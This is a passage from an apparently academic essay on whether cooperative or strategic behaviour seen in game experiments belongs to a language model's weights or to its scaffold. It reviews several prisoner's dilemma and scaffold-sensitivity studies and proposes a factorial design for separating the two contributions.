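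Gringras also estimated how well a model's overall safety score would generalize to different scaffolds and tests, on a scale from 0 (not at all) to 1 (perfectly). The estimate was 0.25, with an interval from 0 to 0.88, which is too wide to tell whether a ranking based on that score is reliable. Claude Opus 4.6 helped build the test software, which could have biased the results. When Gringras left that model out, map-reduce still lowered average safety by 5.6 points.

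### Whether stronger models are less sensitive

*Scaffold Effects on GAIA* (Starace, 2026) tested whether the scaffold matters less as models improve, since a capable model might make up for a poor set-up. It used general-assistant tasks that require searching the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps. Five models attempted 53 easier and 86 harder tasks three times each. The three scaffolds were ReAct, one that writes a plan and then carries it out, and one that divides planning, acting and reviewing among three roles.

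The table shows the gap in accuracy between each model's best and worst scaffold, in percentage points. It leaves out runs that failed because of a fault in the software connection to the Claude models.

| Model | Easier tasks | Harder tasks |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 25 | 26 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 13 | 22 |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 3 | 28 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 6 | 17 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 6 |

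On the easier tasks, the gap in accuracy between a model's best and worst scaffolds shrank from Haiku, the smallest Claude model, to Opus, the largest. It didn't shrink on the harder tasks, where Opus had the largest gap of all five models, with 84% accuracy under its best scaffold and 56% under ReAct. GPT-5.5's gap on the harder tasks was only 6 points, so a strong model doesn't always have a large gap on hard tasks. Chance alone would produce some of the smaller gaps, because the difference between a best and a worst result can never be negative.

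The difference for Opus may come from the scaffolds' tools rather than their structure. The two planning scaffolds had a web search tool and a text editor, whereas ReAct had a web browser and no editor. Both planning scaffolds helped Opus by similar amounts, which fits this explanation. Starace also ran every model with its built-in reasoning switched off, and the gaps might be smaller with it on.

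The ranking also reversed on the harder tasks, where Gemini was more accurate than Opus with ReAct (about 69% to 56%) but less accurate with the three-role scaffold (75% to 84%). If failed runs count as wrong answers instead of being left out, Opus gains only 14 points from the three-role scaffold and stays behind Gemini.

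## What can be attributed to the underlying model

Gemini and Claude Opus swapped ranks on Starace's harder tasks when the scaffold changed, so neither result alone shows which model is better. Claims about strategy have the same problem. A researcher who sees a configuration cooperate and concludes that the model is cooperative is attributing the whole system's behavior to one of its parts. That conclusion can be justified, but it needs more evidence than most game experiments collect.

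### From a cooperative configuration to a cooperative model

Calling a model cooperative ascribes a *strategic disposition* to it, a stable tendency to choose in a certain way across a stated range of strategic situations. The inference needs four premises:

1. The configuration cooperated in most of its decisions.
2. Its choices were responses to the game, and not to something incidental such as the order of the options.
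3. The same weights would also have cooperated with other reasonable scaffolds.
4. They would have done so against other opponents and in other games of the same kind.

Repeated runs can establish that a configuration mostly cooperated, but it is less certain whether it was responding to the game. In Foster's experiment, Gemma 4 always picked whichever move the prompt listed first when it played Row. *From Prompts to Constructs* (Lin, 2027), a review of psychological research on language models, describes a test on moral dilemmas in which changing the labels "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)" reversed many of the models' preferences. Lin separates what a score means from what conclusions a study's design can support, and a good design can't correct for a score that measures the wrong thing.

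A model's average cooperation rate can also be a poor guide to how it plays. In *Payoff scaling shapes cooperation in LLM agents across languages* (Han, Huynh and colleagues, 2026), five models played ten-round prisoner's dilemmas against copies of themselves. Claude Haiku 4.5 cooperated in 37% to 45% of decisions, depending on the size of the payoffs, and Qwen3 in 40% to 49%. Yet Claude usually mixed the two moves within a game, while Qwen tended to cooperate throughout or defect throughout. The prompt told half of the agents they were cooperative and the other half they were selfish. With the smallest payoffs, Qwen's "selfish" agents cooperated 91 percentage points more often than its "cooperative" ones. The "selfish" agents must therefore have cooperated at least 91% of the time and the "cooperative" ones at most 9%, both far from Qwen's average.

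Attributing cooperation to the underlying model assumes that the same weights would have cooperated with other scaffolds. Scaffold sensitivity undermines this assumption. GPT-5.2's cooperation fell from 98% to 23% because its persona appeared as a list instead of prose. Both measurements were sound, but neither justified a conclusion about the model itself.

### What one configuration leaves open

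Vishwarupe and colleagues illustrate their argument with the example of two clinics that use the same model to answer questions about drug interactions. One clinic passes each question straight to the model. The other uses a scaffold that makes the model collect the patient's history, medications and allergies before it recommends anything. The two systems behave differently in ways that matter for safety, but a test of the weights alone can't distinguish them, so the system's behaviour is *not identifiable* from the model.

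They argue from the model to the behaviour of a system, whereas the inference about cooperation goes from the system's behaviour back to the model. It fails for a similar reason. Write the cooperation rate of model i with scaffold j, against a fixed opponent, as

c_ij = μ + m_i + s_j + d_ij,

where μ is the average over all configurations, m_i is the model's main effect, s_j is the scaffold's main effect and d_ij is the interaction. Testing one configuration gives one number for four unknowns. A rate of 90% could come from a cooperative model in a scaffold that makes little difference, or from an uncooperative model in a scaffold that strongly encourages cooperation.

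Testing more configurations removes part of this uncertainty, so some differences in play can be attributed to the model. If two models play with the same scaffold, μ and s_j cancel, and the difference between their rates is the effect of swapping one set of weights for the other under that scaffold. If every model plays with every scaffold, the average difference between models can also be separated from the interaction between model and scaffold.

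Even an experiment that tests every model with every scaffold measures only how each model differs from the other models tested, averaged over those scaffolds. No experiment can measure how much a model cooperates without any scaffold, because the model needs at least a prompt to play the game.

Vishwarupe and colleagues ran a small grid of this kind, although it measured how well answers helped users check them, not strategic play. They tested Claude Opus 4.7, GPT-4o and Llama 4 Scout with four scaffolds each. One scaffold, which explicitly asked the model to help users check its answers, raised Claude's score from 0.42 to the maximum of 2.00, while GPT-4o scored 0.33 with every scaffold. Testing only one of these two models would have been misleading, because the scaffold would have looked useless with GPT-4o and sufficient by itself with Claude.

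### Differences that persist between models

Some experiments find consistent differences between models. In *Strategic Intelligence in Large Language Models*, Payne and Alloui-Cros (2025) held seven prisoner's dilemma tournaments in which language models played each other and programs such as tit-for-tat. After each phase, successful players gained copies and unsuccessful ones lost them. The table shows, as percentages, how often two of the models cooperated overall and how often they cooperated right after a *betrayal*, a round in which they had cooperated and the other player had defected.

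| Tournament | Gemini 2.5 Flash: overall | After a betrayal | GPT-4o mini: overall | After a betrayal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10% chance of ending after each round | 85.2 | 3.4 | 87.6 | 15.5 |
| 25% chance | 76.8 | 1.7 | 87.1 | 18.5 |
| 75% chance | 2.2 | 0.0 | 95.7 | 16.7 |
| 10% chance, with random players re-added | 84.4 | 11.0 | 87.3 | 23.4 |
| 10% chance, mostly language models | 92.5 | 9.1 | 95.7 | 47.3 |

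GPT-4o mini was more cooperative and more forgiving than Gemini in every row. An older pair of models from the same two companies differed in the same way in the other two tournaments. When matches were very likely to end after one round, Gemini almost stopped cooperating, in line with theory, while GPT-4o mini cooperated even more. Payne and Alloui-Cros call such patterns "strategic fingerprints" and regard them as distinctive and persistent.

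However, the experiment used only one scaffold. All the models received identical prompts, with up to 20 past moves and no other memory. It varied the opponents and the expected length of the game, so it supports the premise about other opponents and games, but it doesn't show whether the differences would persist with another scaffold.

The fingerprints are also less precise than they look. They take only the last round into account, although the models saw many more, so one percentage combines a single betrayal after long cooperation with the fifth betrayal by a random player. This may be why GPT-4o mini's forgiveness rose from 15.5% to 47.3% when it played different opponents with the same 10% chance of the game ending. The figure of 16.7% seems to come from only six decisions. Each tournament ran once, and the sampling temperature, which controls how random a model's answers are, differed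 between the two companies' models.

Newer models vary even more. *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026) tested 25 models in 38 games. In the games that measure cooperation, rates ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. The models were much more alike in competitive and coordination games. The nine most advanced models played only against scripted opponents, while the others also played each other, so differences in opponents may explain some of the gaps. But more cooperative opponents would hardly have raised GPT-5 Nano's rate, because it cooperated only 2.1% of the time even after its opponent had cooperated.

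The experiment again used one prompt format. Affonso had planned to vary the cover story, the goal and the personality in the prompt, but did not do so at scale. The results also suggest that models from the same company do not share a strategic style. Among OpenAI's small models, cooperation fell from 50.3% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano, while in Google's Flash series it rose from 8.3% to 56.8%.

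The same model can behave very differently from one experiment to another. GPT-4o mini's figure was 50.3% in this experiment but about 87% in most of the tournaments. The difference was even larger for Llama 3.3 70B. In Liu and colleagues' prisoner's dilemma, it played against a copy of itself, and both cooperated in almost every decision once they could see a past round. In Affonso's games, it cooperated only 14.3% of the time after its opponent had cooperated and 22.2% after a defection. The prompts, games, opponents and announced game lengths all differed, so the scaffold may not be the main cause. But nobody could have predicted one result from the other just by knowing which model was playing.

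### When the strategy is the prompt

One response is that only a configuration, meaning the model together with its scaffold, has a strategy. A strategy responds to past play, and the model receives no record of past play unless a scaffold supplies one. On this view, a question about "the model's strategy" is incomplete unless it specifies the scaffold.

Zhu (2025), in *Reasoning and Behavioral Equilibria in LLM-Nash Games*, turns this idea into a formal theory. The model is fixed, and each player's strategy is the choice of a prompt. Player A picks a prompt x from a set of available prompts and player B picks y. The models turn these prompts, along with whatever information each player has, into probabilities for each move. If U_A(x, y) is A's expected payoff, then x\* and y\* are in equilibrium when

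U_A(x\*, y\*) ≥ U_A(x, y\*) for every available x,

and the same holds for B. If each player has a finite number of prompts and may choose among them at random, at least one equilibrium exists.

An invented example shows how this differs from an ordinary equilibrium. Two people each let the same model play one round of the prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0. They can choose a "fair" prompt, with which the model cooperates 90% of the time, or a "selfish" one, with which it cooperates 20% of the time. The expected payoffs are:

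| | Other player: fair | Other player: selfish |
|---|---|---|
| **Fair** | 2.89, 2.89 | 0.72, 4.22 |
| **Selfish** | 4.22, 0.72 | 1.56, 1.56 |

Both people choose the selfish prompt, and the model still cooperates 20% of the time. An observer might take this for a remnant of goodwill in the weights, when the players simply had no prompt that produced less cooperation. If they gain one that makes the model always defect, both will switch to it and earn 1 point each. The range of strategies that a player's prompts can produce is what Zhu calls *expressiveness*. More of it never hurts against an opponent whose play is fixed, but here it leaves both players worse off. (Zhu's own example, in rock, paper, scissors, doesn't illustrate much, because all four pairs of prompts have an expected payoff of 0.)

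In this theory, the player is the person or program that selects the prompt, and the model is closer to part of the rules. That seems right for many claims about equilibrium play. If a developer tried fifty prompts and kept the one that earned the most, much of the strategy came from the developer's search. But the model's weights still determine how prompts affect its play. With this model, the fair prompt leads to 90% cooperation and the selfish one to 20%, while another model might cooperate 60% of the time with both. The way a model translates prompts into moves can therefore be attributed to the model, even if strategies are attributed to configurations.

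### A pattern across scaffolds

That translation could itself be the model's disposition. Salt dissolves in water and stays solid in oil, and both facts describe the salt. Similarly, GPT-5.2's cooperation rates with a prose persona and with a list would together describe GPT-5.2. Scaffold sensitivity would then be part of the disposition, so it would not prevent us from finding it, and we would not have to decide which of the two rates is the real one.

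A model's complete pattern of behavior includes its responses to every possible prompt. Nearly any model will defect if the prompt orders it to, so nearly every model has a disposition to defect in this sense, along with a disposition to do most other things. Attributing a disposition to a model is useful only once researchers state which scaffolds count and how much weight each one gets. They might then call a model "cooperative" if it cooperates in at least 80% of decisions with every scaffold that shows the game record accurately and doesn't tell the model how to play.

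Even then, a single word is often not enough. "Cooperates until it sees a defection, then stops" lets a reader predict more than "62% cooperative" does. With the range stated, this seems the best available account of what a model tends to do, and the others are best understood as answers to narrower questions.

### Standard scaffolds and neutral changes

Someone who has to choose a model quickly may want something simpler than a whole pattern of results. One proposal is to give every model the same bare scaffold and treat the result as its default behaviour. Water's boiling point is likewise given as 100°C at normal sea-level pressure, an arbitrary but accepted standard. A shared scaffold makes results comparable, and a bare prompt contains few instructions that could account for the behaviour.

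The usual reply is that no scaffold is neutral. Leaving out the history is also a choice, and it makes reciprocity impossible because the model can't see the other player's earlier moves. Gemma-3-12B almost always defected without a history and always cooperated when it could see one previous round. It would be odd to call defection its natural behaviour just because the prompt without a history was shorter.

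When models respond differently to scaffolds, their ranking can depend on which scaffold is chosen as the standard. *The Double Measurement Confound in Agent Benchmarks* (2026) reports on three models that handled 15 simulated customer-service tasks with each of four scaffolds. Changing only the scaffold moved GPT-4o's success rate by up to 0.267, or four tasks, and a scaffold with worked examples tripled the gap between Claude Sonnet and Claude Haiku. Random variation amounted to about two tasks, so the experiment is too small to show how much the ranking depends on the scaffold.

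Researchers can still compare models using a standard scaffold, provided they name the scaffold when they state the result. Using several standard scaffolds would be better, because researchers could see whether the models rank in the same order with each one.

There may be no neutral scaffold, but some changes to a game are neutral. Multiplying every payoff by the same positive number leaves the game strategically identical, so a player who cares only about the payoffs should play the same way. Han and colleagues multiplied the payoffs by ten different factors, from 0.01 to 1,000. Grok 4.20's cooperation rate varied between 27% and 91%, while Claude Haiku 4.5's varied by 8 percentage points. The researchers conclude that cooperation rates should not count as fixed traits of a model. Still, the choice of model, alone and in combination with the language of the prompt, explained most of the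 variation in their results.

Tests that describe the same game in different ways measure how much a model's score depends on the description, without requiring anyone to decide which prompt is the natural one. A difference between models is worth interpreting only if it is larger than that effect. If a model's cooperation changes by 30 points when payoffs are given in cents instead of dollars, a 10-point lead over another model means little.

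### Abilities that a scaffold brings out

Another view is that the best scaffold reveals the most about a model. The weights don't change during play, so a prompt that contains no new information can only bring out behavior the weights already make possible. When GPT-4 began to take turns in the Battle of the Sexes after it was asked to predict its partner's move, it used an ability that the original prompt had not brought out.

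One success that luck and outside help can't explain shows that the underlying model is able to produce a behaviour, even if it fails a hundred times with worse prompts. Showing that the model tends to behave that way takes evidence from many prompts, because a model that cooperates with only one prompt in fifty isn't generally cooperative.

The argument also requires that the scaffold did not produce the ability by itself. One way to check is to keep the scaffold and replace the model with a much weaker one. If the result stays the same, the scaffold probably supplied the ability, but if performance collapses, the original model's weights contributed something that the weaker model's weights lack.

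### Masks and mimics

Philosophers who study dispositions have long known that an object's behaviour can be a misleading guide to its tendencies. A fragile glass wrapped in thick padding won't break when it falls, because the padding *masks* its fragility without reducing it. A sturdy metal cup might shatter when it falls if a small explosive attached to it goes off on impact, in which case the explosive *mimics* fragility. Dropping the glass without the padding, or the cup without the explosive, would show whether each is fragile by itself.

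A scaffold can mask a model's disposition or mimic one, but nobody can remove a scaffold without putting another in its place. People broadly agree on what an ordinary fall is for a glass. Anyone who calls a scaffold a mask or a mimic has already assumed which conditions are ordinary for a model.

Suppose a model cooperates 95% of the time when it sees two rounds, but rarely when it sees eighty rounds that include defections. One could say that the long record masks the model's cooperativeness, or equally that the short record makes it look cooperative by hiding the evidence that would have made it retaliate. Liu and colleagues write that comparing one model with short and long records separates the effect of memory from the model's "underlying strategic orientation". The comparison measures the effect of memory, but it doesn't isolate the orientation, because a short record is also a scaffold.

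Cooperation partly recovered when Liu and colleagues replaced old rounds with invented cooperation, which suggests that the model responds to the content of the history rather than the length of the prompt. If so, masking is probably the wrong description. A player that cooperates with cooperators and punishes defectors has the same disposition in both conditions, and only the evidence it sees has changed. Masking would fit better if the length of the prompt were getting in the way, much as padding stops a glass from breaking without making it less fragile.

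A model that passes on a solver's move is the clearest case of a mimic, because the strategy comes from the solver. Only the ability to describe the position and the tendency to follow advice can be attributed to the model's weights. These matter to anyone who builds such a system, but they are not skill at the game.

Two copies of a model have identical weights but different memory files. One has a note that its partner has always repaid its trust, and the other has a note that the partner can't be trusted. The first copy cooperates and the second defects. Since the weights are identical, they can't explain the difference. The two configurations have different strategies, but the model's underlying disposition is the same and leads to different moves when it has different information. Two people of similar temperament would also act differently if they had met different partners.

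How much of a model's play can be attributed to the underlying model depends partly on how the notes are worded. A note such as "The partner defected in rounds 3 and 7" gives the model evidence to interpret, so its response shows something about the underlying model. If the note instead says "Always defect", a model that defects is mostly showing that it follows instructions.

What can be attributed to the model also depends on who wrote the notes. If an experimenter wrote the notes for both copies, only the way the copies read them can be attributed to the model. If each copy wrote its own after earlier games, the same weights reached different conclusions because of luck in those games and randomness in the sampled answers. With two different models, a persistent difference in what they write would come from a difference in their weights, even though it would affect their play through a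 file outside the weights. An experiment can trace this effect only by swapping the files between the models.

### A study that could separate the contributions

Ye and colleagues provide a good starting point, because they used scripted opponents and decided in advance which comparisons to make within each model. The following design extends this to comparisons between models and adds an exchange of memories. Four models play a repeated prisoner's dilemma with payoffs of 5, 3, 1 and 0 and a 97% chance of another round, with these scaffolds and opponents:

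| Scaffolds | Opponents |
|---|---|
| Last round only | Tit-for-tat |
| Complete record | Always defects |
| Complete record and the model's own notes | Always cooperates |
| Complete record and a request to predict the next move | Cooperates except in round 5 |

Every model plays with every scaffold against every opponent, which makes 64 combinations. The opponents are scripted, so changing the scaffold doesn't change the rules they follow. The last two opponents make the same moves until round 5, so any difference in how a model treats them afterwards is its response to a single defection. In half of the games, all payoffs are ten times as large, a neutral change because their relative sizes stay the same.

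The researchers play 100 games per combination, using the same set of pre-drawn game lengths for each. Games average 33 rounds, so this takes about 210,000 decisions, roughly as many as Han and colleagues recorded. If the cooperation rate varies between games with a standard deviation of 40 points, the standard error is 4 points for one combination, 5.7 for a difference between two and 8 for an interaction. The study could therefore detect an interaction of 20 points, but not one of 10.

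For the exchange of memories, all four models read the same 20 recorded games and write a note about the player they have seen. Using the same recordings matters because models that wrote about their own games would be describing different events. Each model then plays new games with each of the four notes, with no note, and with the raw record. For two of the models, the cooperation rates against tit-for-tat might look like this:

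| | Note written by X | Note written by Y |
|---|---|---|
| **X plays** | 80% | 35% |
| **Y plays** | 75% | 30% |

When each model plays with its own notes, X cooperates 50 points more than Y. Swapping the notes shows that 45 of those points come from the note and only 5 from the model playing. The gap is therefore mostly due to the different lessons X and Y draw from the same games, because they react almost identically to what they read. If 5 points had come from the note and 45 from the model playing, the difference would lie in how the two models use a note, and giving Y a better one would hardly help.

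The researchers would state before the first game which conclusion each result supports:

| Result | Claim it would support |
|---|---|
| X cooperates more than Y in all 16 combinations of scaffold and opponent | X is more cooperative than Y across the tested range |
| X leads with some scaffolds and Y with others | A ranking only for a named scaffold |
| X cooperates with cooperators and defects against defectors, whatever the scaffold | X has a disposition to reciprocate within this range |
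| X rarely cooperates again after round 5 when it sees the complete record, but does when it sees only the last round | X's forgiveness depends on the visible record |
| All four models play alike with one scaffold but not with others | That scaffold largely determines play, so results with it can't rank the models |
| A model's cooperation changes when all payoffs are ten times as large | Part of its score reflects the way the prompt describes the game |
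| Cooperation follows the note when models exchange notes | The cause lies in what the models write |
| Cooperation stays with the player when models exchange notes | The cause lies in how the models choose, given the same information |

Even a model that led in all 16 combinations might lose its lead with an untested scaffold. The researchers could check this by predicting each model's cooperation rate with one scaffold from its results with the other three, and repeating this for each scaffold. If these predictions are much more accurate than simply using the average rate of all the models with that scaffold, knowing the model helps predict behavior beyond the conditions already tested. If they are no more accurate, the study has measured 16 configurations but found no disposition that carries over between scaffolds.
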